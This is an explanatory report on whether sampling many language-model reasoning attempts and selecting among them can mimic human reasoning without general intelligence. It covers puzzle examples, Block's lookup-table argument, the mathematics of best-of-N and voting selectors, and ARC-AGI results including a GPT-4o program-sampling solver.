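# Can sampling and selecting many reasoning attempts produce human-like reasoning without general intelligence?

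## The question and the two competing accounts

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Before answering a hard question, many current models write out text that resembles a person working through the problem, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A model picks each word partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can produce different chains. Developers use this variation by running the model many times and either keeping the best attempt or training the model on the successful ones. The question is whether this kind of sampling and selection can produce human-like reasoning in a system without general intelligence.

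The text of a good reasoning chain is consistent with both accounts. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that training against automatically checkable rewards leads models to develop strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans", in which they break a problem into intermediate calculations and go back and forth until they have worked it out. The text could look this way because the model can reason, or because a filter removed the attempts that did not look like reasoning.

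### One puzzle, two ways to solve it

Rafael Harth's *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a puzzle. Seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Four adjacent cards each lie between two cards with the same number, and the other three each lie between two cards with different numbers. The task is to name seven numbers that fit.

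Harth doubts that anyone could answer in a single step, though many people could with a little thought. A solver may first try all zeros. Getting four adjacent cards with matching neighbours would then take six zeros, but the seventh card, whatever it shows, would also sit between two zeros, so one card too many would have matching neighbours. The solver next notices that cards 1, 3 and 5 must show the same number, as must cards 2, 4 and 6, but that the two groups can differ from each other. The sequence 0-1-0-1-0-1-2, which alternates two numbers and ends with a third, satisfies every condition.

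A machine might print these steps because some part of it tracks the constraint, so each line limits what the next can be. Or it might write thousands of chains, each fluently combining moves that puzzle-solvers make in its training text (try zeros, try alternating, change one card), and pass the last line of each to a short program that tests the seven numbers and deletes the chains that fail. A reader who sees only the surviving chain sees a false start, an insight and a correction, in the right order.

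For this puzzle, filtering takes few attempts. If every card shows a digit from 0 to 9, there are ten million possible sequences, and 5,040 of them fit, because there are seven places for the odd card and 10 × 9 × 8 ways to choose three different digits. Blind guessing succeeds about once in 2,000 tries. A machine that alternates two random digits over six cards and adds a random seventh succeeds 72% of the time, since it fails only when two of its three digits coincide. A machine with a partial understanding of the puzzle could succeed at any rate between these two.

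### The two accounts and what they predict

A system that samples and selects has a generator, which produces candidate attempts, and a selector, which chooses among them. The generator is usually a language model, and sometimes a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions or reason. The selector can be a program that checks the attempts, a vote, or another model that scores or judges them. The selection account is that human-like reasoning comes from combining a selector with many attempts by a generator of limited ability, with no general intelligence in the system. The general-ability account is that it comes from a broad ability, which shows in few attempts and carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

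General intelligence has no agreed definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to those tasks. He does not count skill alone as intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough data. For example, a hashtable (a simple storage structure) that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has seen could play any video game well with unlimited examples, but it would never get better at generalising. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of abstract-reasoning tests for AI, gives a similar definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026): a system has artificial general intelligence if it can acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person does. This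 report uses that definition, with Chollet's proviso that generality is a matter of degree and relative to a range of tasks. The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it.

The two accounts differ first in how many attempts a model should need. If its success depends on selection, single attempts mostly fail, the share of problems solved rises with more attempts, and performance drops to the generator's own level when the selector is removed. If its success comes from a broad ability, one of the first attempts usually succeeds and the hundredth adds little. The count has to include attempts made during training, because a model that has learned from its own filtered successes may answer in one attempt only after thousands were discarded in training, much as Chollet's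 hashtable relies on examples stored beforehand.

The two accounts should be easier to tell apart on unfamiliar tasks. Sampling and selection works only if the generator produces a good attempt and the selector can identify it. On a new kind of problem, correct chains of reasoning may be so rare that finding one takes impractically many attempts, or there may be no checker. A broad reasoning ability might lose some accuracy on unfamiliar problems, but it should not suddenly need a thousand times as many attempts.

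Errors are harder to interpret as evidence. If the reasoning comes from sampling and selection, a checker that looks only at the final answer will accept reasoning chains with invalid steps, and a weak generator's failed attempts should vary widely. If the model has a real ability to reason, its right answers should mostly rest on valid steps, and its mistakes should cluster where the problem is hard. But people also reach right answers through faulty reasoning, so a few invalid steps in a model's chain prove little.

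Backtracking is even weaker evidence, because the person with the seven cards produced a candidate, tested it and threw it away, which is sampling and selection on a tiny scale. The two accounts differ on how many candidates it takes and how much each failure improves the next attempt.

### What "human-like" can mean

A system can resemble people in its answers alone. For the card puzzle, this only requires finding a sequence that fits, which a guesser with a checker can do easily. A system can also resemble people in its errors and effort, by trying all zeros first, slowing down on the puzzles that slow people down, and failing where they fail. Or it can resemble them in process, so that what happens inside it corresponds to what happens when a person thinks.

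Evidence that a system resembles humans in one way is weak evidence that it resembles them in others. Chollet gives the example of chess, which in people calls on planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. In the 1970s, many researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities to become champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its success revealed very little about human cognition, because a program can play chess using shortcuts that no person takes.

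Reasoning the way people do is a stricter requirement than being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines Martians who behave exactly like people but whose minds run on very different mechanisms. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because of that difference. If he is right, finding that models do not reason as people do would not settle whether they have general intelligence.

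### A generator without an assessor

Harth gives a reason to expect something like the selection account to hold for language models. The human brain, in his view, has two functionally distinct components for intellectual work. One generates thoughts unconsciously, so a person is aware only of the end result. The other assesses those thoughts, as when someone mulls over an idea and gradually sees that it is worse than it first seemed. Harth says language models have the generator but no specialised part for assessment, though he does not claim that they cannot assess at all. He also grants that a generator can in principle reason in sequence by itself. It writes step A, reads the problem together with A, writes step B, and so on, but one wrong step ruins everything after it.

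He tried the card puzzle on several models. In April 2023, GPT-4 immediately guessed wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning but solved the puzzle only occasionally. A later model from the Chinese company DeepSeek checked its conclusions and retried at great length. It hit on the key idea several times but still submitted a wrong answer, while the same company's reasoning model, R1, solved the puzzle. A handful of transcripts on one puzzle is thin evidence, but the DeepSeek failure illustrates the argument well, because the system generated the right idea and did not identify it as correct.

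On this basis, Harth estimated in February 2025 that DeepSeek and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could manage about four dependent steps in a row. He admits that he guessed the figures and that the two-component theory rests on a shaky foundation. In the comments under his post, he says he expects difficulty to grow exponentially with the length of an argument, partly because DeepSeek kept rechecking things it had got right. One reader replies that DeepSeek R1's training gave it no incentive to be brief, so it may simply have rechecked its work as a student would with two hours left in an exam. Others ask why an assessor should be harder to build than a generator once companies know they lack an assessor. Harth answers that the brain has a great deal of specialised architecture for assessment. Another commenter thinks it has very little, and both call this a crux of their disagreement.

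The estimate of four steps is surely too low for newer models. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported, in a note that Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. By September, in one of ARC Prize's test set-ups, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar games. The distinction between generating and assessing still matters, though, because these models may have acquired an assessor through training or may simply search more, and the number of failed attempts before a success cannot be known from the solution alone.

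Another part of Harth's argument, about how easily reasoning can be checked, has held up better. He distinguishes reasoning that nobody can easily verify, such as a chess player's choice of a quiet bishop retreat without an engine to confirm it, and he treats inventing a new concept as a harder case of the same thing. He thinks the card puzzle, mathematics problems and essentially all benchmarks are easy to check. In those cases, good attempts can be selected with little effort. If selection explains what models can do, their ability should decline as checking becomes harder.

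### The machine that looks everything up

Block's paper describes the limiting case of behaviour without intelligence. He is criticising the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because the language has finitely many words. Block imagines a team of programmers who pick out and store all the strings that read as conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He attributes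 any intelligence it displays to the programmers, because they generated and judged all the conversations in advance and the machine only matches strings.

Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, and he himself raises the objection that it would be too large to build. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's test takes a hundred of them, the machine must store 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) treats this size as the central issue, because the table works but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Stuart Shieber (2006), a computer scientist at Harvard, argued that passing the test can serve as statistical, if not logical, proof of intelligence, given weak assumptions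 about what can physically exist. His later supplement, *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014), works out how long a test a memorising machine could pass, given the radius and information density of its storage.

The card puzzle shows the same pattern on a small scale. In a version with 21 cards, of which eighteen adjacent ones must have matching neighbours, only 15,120 of 10<sup>21</sup> sequences fit, or about one in 66 quadrillion. Blind sampling has almost no chance of finding one, but someone who has understood the seven-card version can solve the longer one by alternating two numbers and adding a third. An observer can therefore learn more from how the number of attempts grows with the length of the problem than from success at any single length.

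Block considers whether to define intelligence partly by the ability to avert the exponential explosion of search, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held to be the task of intelligence. He replies that "avert" is ambiguous. If postponing the explosion for long enough is sufficient, some compressed variant of his machine might qualify as intelligent. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thought may also only postpone it. Heavy sampling on problems of ordinary size therefore does not by itself show that a system lacks intelligence.

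### Which part lacks general intelligence?

"Without general intelligence" may describe the generator, the selector or the whole system, and the claim can be true of one and false of another. The program that checks seven cards clearly lacks general intelligence, and a generator that writes plausible text about puzzles may have little, but the combination may still have some. A selector can also add intelligence of its own. If a person reads a thousand attempts and keeps the good one, some of the reasoning in the result is that person's, and the same may be true of a strong judging model.

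Human intelligence can also enter a model's output through its training text. One commenter on Harth's essay argues that models rely on concepts that people built up, each from earlier ones, and handed over ready-made. That sounds like Block's remark about his programmers, but Block explicitly refuses to extend the remark to every machine that intelligent people design. In his view, a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, as children do, whatever they owe to their parents. The lookup machine is stupid because its processing is so elementary, and he adds that it would be equally stupid if a cosmic accident had produced it. A reasoning chain that is correct by luck is a similar accident on a smaller scale.

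Chollet draws the boundary differently again. In his formal scheme, the intelligent system is the process that turns experience into skill, such as a neural network's training algorithm. The finished network that plays one game is a "skill program", a fixed product of that process. On this reading, the generality could lie in a training procedure that filters a model's attempts, and the resulting model could be less general than its answers suggest.

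If the generator and selector together matched people in every domain and learned new skills just as efficiently, the system would have general intelligence by ARC Prize's definition, even if its parts were unintelligent. It would then be a contradiction to say that it reasoned like a person without general intelligence. A system that needed a million times as much experience to reach the same skills would not qualify. The question is therefore most relevant to limited domains, where selection might reproduce human reasoning in school mathematics or grid puzzles but fail outside them. It also remains relevant for anyone who, like Block, defines intelligence by process, because on such a definition matching human behaviour can never be sufficient for intelligence. Ben-Yami disagrees with Block in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, not its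 internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, sufficiently broad behavioural tests could also determine whether a language model is intelligent.

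## How sampling and selection work, and how much selection can add

Block's lookup machine picks from conversations that people composed in advance. A language model has to produce its own candidates, and we can largely calculate how much selecting among them can improve the result.

In the basic procedure, a generator attempts the same problem N times. Each attempt starts from the problem alone, so the attempts are independent draws from the range of answers the generator tends to give. A selector then picks one of the attempts.

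The selector that takes the least compute is a majority vote, also called self-consistency. It ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. Best-of-N scores every attempt and returns the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good an attempt is. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) describes a weighted version, which adds up the scores of all attempts that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) uses no second model. It scores each attempt by the generator's certainty, calculated from the probabilities the generator assigns as it writes. Where a program can test an attempt, as with the seven cards, the selector accepts or rejects it.

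### How far more attempts reach

Suppose a generator solves a certain problem in a share p of its attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A generator that succeeds once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001) has a 1% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a thousand. It needs about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%. For a set of problems, pass@k, also called coverage, is the share for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This is the share that a perfect selector could get right.

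The formula applies to a single problem, and using it with an average success rate gives badly wrong results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which succeeds on 27% of its attempts on average across 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. If every problem were equally hard for the model, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Mixing in attempts from Google's Gemma-7B adds only 1.6 percentage points, because it fails on largely the same problems. If the two models' failures were independent, the gain would have been five points.

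Coverage still keeps rising with more attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, drew 10,000 attempts per problem, and on those samples Llama's coverage of MATH eventually reaches 98%. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses at a number. But a problem that a model seems unable to solve is often one that it solves very rarely, and selection can pick out those rare correct attempts.

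### The limit on what a selector adds

Let A be any set of attempts, such as the correct ones, or the ones that read like a person's reasoning. A selector can return an attempt from A only if at least one of the N draws lies in A. The probability of that is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities, so

P(the chosen attempt is in A) ≤ N × P(a single draw is in A)

Nothing in this derivation depends on how the selector chooses. The bound holds for a vote, a reward model, a human expert or a judge far more intelligent than any person, as long as the judge only picks and does not edit. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, use the same bound to work out how many draws it takes to imitate one probability distribution with samples from another. (This is Adam Block, not the philosopher.)

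One can measure the gain in bits, where each bit is a doubling of probability. Since N draws multiply the probability of A by at most N, one round of selection adds at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits. The limit is 10 bits for 1,024 draws, and about 13 for a well-known puzzle solver that drew about 8,000 programs per puzzle. Raising the limit by one bit requires twice as many draws, and any gain that selection doesn't provide has to come from the generator.

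Blind guessing solves the seven-card puzzle about once in 2,000 tries, so selection has to add 11 bits, which it can do with a few thousand draws. The 21-card version requires 56 bits. Selecting from 1,024 draws supplies 10 bits, so the generator has to supply the other 46, which it can do only if it is already biased toward alternating sequences.

Ten bits is also a maximum, and the average gain is lower. Earlier papers calculated the average distance between the output of best-of-n and the generator's own output as log n − (n − 1)/n, in natural units of information, which comes to 8.6 bits for 1,024 draws. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound and that the true distance can be far smaller. For example, if a generator is right half the time and the scores only separate right from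 wrong, selection can add at most one bit, however many draws are made.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that best-of-N can nearly match a stronger model if the generator gives enough probability to that model's answers. It also proves that, without this coverage, best-of-N falls short under at least one scoring rule. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which no selection method can match a target distribution when there are too few draws. This matters for human-like reasoning because reproducing the full range of ways people reason about a problem requires more from the generator than producing one chain of reasoning that a person might have written.

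### How selectors fail

Real selectors usually fall well short of these limits. On the MATH samples, a majority vote among Llama's attempts stays near 43% accuracy while coverage rises to 98%, because on many problems the correct answer appears too rarely to win the vote.

The result of a vote depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on how many there are. If a generator gives the right answer in 20% of attempts and spreads the rest evenly over eighty wrong answers, the right answer will win almost every large vote. With a generator that is right twice as often, in 40% of attempts, but gives the same wrong answer in 45%, the right answer will lose almost every large vote. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) studies the limit of infinitely many votes, where the outcome is the generator's most frequent answer, right or wrong. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest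 for school students, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scores 90.0% in this limit and a smaller model from Nvidia scores 73.0%. A weighted vote of the two reaches 93.3%, because the weaker model's votes can overturn a wrong majority.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that on a problem where the most frequent answer is wrong, the accuracy of the vote falls to 0 as coverage rises to 1. Such problems are common in hard material. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that a vote over 64 attempts was less accurate than a single attempt on most problems when small models answered difficult science questions. Neither agreement among the votes nor the generator's uncertainty about individual words showed which problems to leave out.

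Reasoning at length may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of the same models on and off over five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The overall loss was modest, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome. The finding fits the general-ability account, which predicts that errors cluster, but training that narrows a model's range of answers could have the same effect.

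Reward models fail differently, as an example from Rakhsha and colleagues shows. A small model answers a mathematics question correctly in 30% of attempts. Best-of-N raises that figure, but it stays below 80% however large N becomes, because the highest-scoring wrong attempts score as well as many correct ones. With 64 attempts on each of 500 such questions, about 175 questions had a success rate between 10% and 90%, so a second run could easily give a different result on any of them.

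A checker that accepts or rejects has a ceiling too. Suppose that 1% of attempts are correct, and that a checker accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. From 10,000 attempts it accepts 100 correct and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted attempts are correct. More draws enlarge both groups in the same proportion. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that submits a random accepted attempt. If a is the share of attempts that are both correct and accepted, and s the share accepted, the system succeeds with probability (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>). With the numbers above, this gives:

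| Attempts drawn | At least one is correct | The submitted one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Reducing false acceptances from 5% to 0.1% would raise the ceiling to 91%. A weaker generator lowers it: if only one attempt in a thousand is correct, only 2% of the attempts the original checker accepts are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by Bayes' theorem. This is a problem for the selection account, because selection is least reliable when the generator is weak, which is when it is most needed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern in a set of programming tasks. The easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, and the tests are more likely to accept a wrong program on the harder ones that remain. If wrong programs have bad consequences, further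 sampling soon does more harm than good, and weaker models cannot match the best ones by sampling more.

Asking more judges does not always help. Iyengar used eight language models to judge answers to 500 MATH problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors were less alike, and using nine judgements helped by as much as 4.8 percentage points. Fixed software tests can also accept wrong answers, and they become worse selectors as the generator improves. They passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o.

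A stronger model can also overrule a weaker model's vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts the wrong answers an override corrects and the right answers it spoils. Overrides by another model could improve on the weaker model's vote, but the comparisons did not establish an advantage over using the better model alone. The stronger model, acting as selector, may therefore be supplying most of the ability.

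### Selecting more than once

The limit of log<sub>2</sub> N bits applies to one round of selection among finished attempts. A system that selects after every step gets a new round each time.

If a generator gets each step of a 20-step chain right with probability 0.5, and one wrong step ruins the chain, all 20 steps succeed about once in a million attempts (2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576), or about 21 million step draws. With a perfect step checker, the system redraws each step until the checker accepts it, which takes two draws per step on average, or 40 in all. Both methods have to find 20 bits, but the checker lets the system find them one at a time. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this gap in general form, with 2<sup>D</sup> × D draws against 2D for a chain of length D.

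The saving requires a much better checker. Botta and colleagues define a process verifier as one that can determine whether an unfinished attempt could still become correct. A checker that could always do this for a proof could almost find the proof alone, by testing every possible next step and keeping one it accepts. Stepwise selection therefore shifts much of the reasoning from the generator to the checker.

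An imperfect step checker still helps a lot. If it accepts every right step and 5% of wrong ones, each accepted step is right with probability 0.95, and all 20 are right 38% of the time. If a checker with the same error rate judged only finished chains, about one in 50,000 accepted chains would be correct. But small errors build up as the chain grows, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can make standard methods fail catastrophically. The paper presents an algorithm that sometimes goes back and redraws earlier steps, and proves that it tolerates the checker's errors better.

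Voting can replace the step checker if the generator is right more often than not. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this by sampling answers to each small step until one answer led by a fixed number of votes. If nine votes in ten are right and the rest all go to the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of eight votes gives the wrong result about once in 43 million steps, so a million steps in a row succeed about 98% of the time. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The method needs a task that divides into small steps, and it fails wherever the most common answer to a step is wrong.

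Retraining a generator on its selected attempts is another way to select repeatedly. Three rounds of 1,024 draws could in principle add 30 bits, enough to turn a one-in-a-billion answer into a likely one. But the first round would almost certainly contain no correct answer, so the selector would have to recognise and reward partial progress. The selector's mistakes also accumulate. *NOVA* (2026) shows that wrong results that pass the check lead the generator to repeat and reinforce them in later rounds. According to *Mining or Synthesis?*, heavy sampling adds to the problem because it brings very hard problems into the training data, and accepted attempts at these are especially likely to be wrong.

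### Attempts that learn from failures

Independent attempts make no use of earlier failures, but a person who has seen why all zeros cannot work will not try them again. Many current models do something similar within one chain of thought. They write an attempt, criticise it and start again, with the failed attempt still in the text they are continuing. In the theoretical paper *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (July 2026), Wolf, Wies and Shashua work out when this beats independent sampling.

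They treat a problem as a tree in which a solution takes up to n steps and each point offers up to W next steps. After a failed attempt, a reflection marks one step as wrong. Each mark reduces that step's probability in later attempts by a constant factor, and the next attempt can restart from any earlier point that the marks have not ruled out.

The benefit depends on which step the reflection marks. In a 20-step chain with two options per step, ruling out a wrong first step removes half of the million possible chains. Ruling out a wrong last step removes one. If reflections tend to find the earliest error, Wolf and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

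nWm + (nW / rη) × log(1/γ) + (1/r²) × log(1/δ)

Here m is the most times a mistake may have to recur before the reflection reliably detects it, r is the minimum probability that it then marks the right place, η is the strength of each mark, γ is the lowest probability the generator gives to a correct next step, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. The number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain, whereas with independent sampling it grows exponentially. Rare steps also require far fewer attempts. A step the generator takes once in a thousand times needs about a thousand independent draws, but it enters this formula only as log(1,000), or about 7.

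The theorem has four assumptions. The generator must give some probability to a correct next step at every point on the correct path. Reflection must find the earliest error reasonably often once the same mistake has recurred. Marking a step as wrong must make that step less likely, and the model must never resume from a point after a step it has marked as wrong.

The advantage disappears unless reflections catch errors early. If reflections on a 40-step chain catch only second-half errors until none remain, the chance of a correct first step does not improve during the first million attempts. If they find each error a few steps late, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the delay. Encouragement is riskier than criticism, because marking a wrong step as promising makes a correct solution less likely.

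The evidence that real models meet these conditions is limited. Wolf and colleagues inserted single errors into arithmetic and equation-solving chains and asked a small model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, to find the earliest wrong step. It often picked the right step and occasionally a later one, but a single error inserted into otherwise correct arithmetic is easy to find. They also had a small reasoning model attempt AIME 2025 problems and repeatedly estimated its chance of success from the text so far. This chance generally rose in several stages in successful chains, but stayed low and fluctuated in failed ones. Most self-corrections changed it little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. In many failed chains, the model looped back to a line of reasoning it had already rejected, which violates the fourth assumption.

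Independent draws with a check at the end can turn a one-in-a-thousand chance of success into a probable success, but the number of draws needed soon becomes impractical as the chance falls further. The selection account can therefore explain a long chain of correct reasoning in two ways. Either the generator was already close to the solution, or something in the system assesses unfinished attempts well, which Harth thought language models could not do. Wolf and colleagues argue that finding a wrong step is much simpler than finding a solution, so a fairly modest assessor might be enough. The selection account still holds if the assessor works only on problems like those in its training, but an assessor that also found errors in unfamiliar kinds of problem would have much of the broad ability that the rival account describes.

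Success in few attempts does not by itself show general ability either. A model that succeeds at pass@1 may have tried and abandoned dozens of approaches within its single chain of thought, using each to inform the next.

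## Abstract puzzles solved by sampling many candidate answers

In 2019, alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet published a set of grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, that test how well a system can work out a rule it has never seen. People have tried to solve them with systems ranging from search programs that learn nothing to the largest reasoning models. The systems' scores show fairly clearly how much sampling and selection can do on one type of task.

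### How the puzzles work

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually two to five, with cells in up to ten colours. A single unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to move all the scattered coloured blocks to the bottom of the grid. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell correct. The current rules allow two guesses.

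Chollet wanted puzzles that nobody could prepare for. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains that every puzzle has its own rule and requires only very basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist. Knowledge of facts or language doesn't help. Official scores come from hidden puzzles, whose answers should not be in any model's training text. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

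These precautions worked well against models that answered directly from what they had learned. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold, but the best ARC-AGI-1 score reached only about 34%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, at 9% on the public test puzzles and 5% on a hidden set.

Search solved some of the ARC puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20% by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Other teams did much the same with different operations, and all the entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes this to most of the puzzles needing only one or two steps of reasoning. A library of 100 operations yields 10,000 two-step programs, which a computer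 can try in moments, but 10 billion five-step programs.

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but requires longer reasoning. Some puzzles combine several rules, some apply a rule in steps that depend on earlier ones, and some contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape. In May 2025, the winning program from 2020 scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2024 contest fell from 56% to 2.5%, and OpenAI's o3 from 53% to 3%. Part of the drop is due to the designers choosing puzzles that naive search would fail on. Still, the abilities of the search programs and early reasoning models did not carry over to longer combinations of the same basic ideas.

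People did much better, although leaderboards overstate the gap. The human score on ARC-AGI-2 is listed as 100% because, for each puzzle in the final set, at least two of the two to ten members of the public who tried it solved it. This score measures coverage, like a model's pass@k, except that each attempt came from a different person. Individual attempts at a test grid succeeded 66% of the time.

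### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024; "SoTA" means state of the art) describes a solver that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built in about six days. His prompt showed GPT-4o a puzzle as an image and in several text versions, along with hand-written examples of careful reasoning. GPT-4o then reasoned about the rule and wrote a Python program to apply it, repeating this about 5,000 times per puzzle.

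A computer ran each program on the example grids to check its outputs. If few programs passed, Greenblatt took the 12 that came closest, showed GPT-4o what each had actually produced, and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions. The three answers that the passing programs produced most often for the new grid became the guesses.

| Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1,024 with the first prompt | 25% |
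| 1,024 with the best prompt | 30% |
| 2,048 with the best prompt | 34% |
| 5,120 with four prompts | 37% |
| 5,120, plus 3,040 revisions | 50% |

As the selection account predicts, GPT-4o usually fails when it answers once, but its score rises steadily with more attempts. In Greenblatt's fit, each doubling of attempts adds about three percentage points, so further gains soon require an impractical number of attempts. He estimated that his full method would need about two million samples per puzzle to reach 70%, his guess at a typical online worker's score. ARC Prize estimated that beating the test this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, and added that people consider and check only a handful of possible solutions.

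Under the log<sub>2</sub> N limit, choosing from 5,120 programs adds at most 12.3 bits of information. If the first round has an even chance of solving a puzzle, GPT-4o must write a program that gives the right answer at least once in about 10,000 attempts. Even that success rate requires a lot of information, because a ten-by-ten grid in ten colours can be filled in 10<sup>100</sup> ways. Picking out the correct one takes 332 bits, so about 320 must come from GPT-4o. Many of those bits are easy to get, since the output often copies much of the input, but random programs would almost never produce the correct grid.

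Revisions raised accuracy far more per sample than first drafts did. Greenblatt's trend line implies that reaching 50% with first drafts alone would have taken about 100,000 of them, so the 3,040 revisions replaced roughly 95,000 extra first drafts, or about 30 each. The selector counted the cells each failed program got wrong, so it could favor programs that were closer to correct, and GPT-4o could see exactly where the output differed from the target.

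### Does choosing among programs count as learning?

Greenblatt used the result to argue against Chollet, who had said that language models do not learn anything when they meet a new task. According to Greenblatt, at least one of these three claims must be false:

1. Reaching 50% on these puzzles requires at least a little learning during each puzzle.
2. Choosing among a few thousand programs does not count as learning in the usual sense.
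3. Current language models never learn while they are running.

He accepted the first two and rejected the third. His argument for the second amounts to the log<sub>2</sub> N limit. Picking the best of 6,000 programs works only if the model's programs are already close to the right one, so the examples in the prompt must have changed what GPT-4o wrote. He thought this learning was real but much weaker than a person's, because otherwise he would not have needed thousands of samples.

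The first claim seems to me the weakest of the three, because the 2020 contestants together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles with searches that learned only which programs fitted each puzzle. Greenblatt acknowledged this worry, but thought it applied much less to his method, which had no hand-built library of grid operations. That is a fair reply about GPT-4o, but it turns a claim about the test into a claim about his solver. Even then, a model could write a suitable program once in 10,000 attempts by recombining code from its training text. We can infer from the limit that the generator supplied most of the answer, but not whether it learned a rule or recombined familiar code in response to the examples.

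A commenter on Greenblatt's post quoted Chollet describing the solver differently, as program synthesis, in which a computer generates many programs and keeps those that work. The number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length, and a language model helps by steering the search towards programs more likely to work. On this view, the ability to solve the puzzles belongs to the model and the search combined.

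Other commenters gave much of the credit to Greenblatt. One called the solver a human-AI system, and another pointed out that a person, not GPT-4o, had studied the test and devised the method. Greenblatt replied that human engineers need schools and design software, yet nobody says they cannot do engineering. He also said that most of his effort went into making up for GPT-4o's poor vision, since the model misread the colours in any image larger than about 12 by 12 cells.

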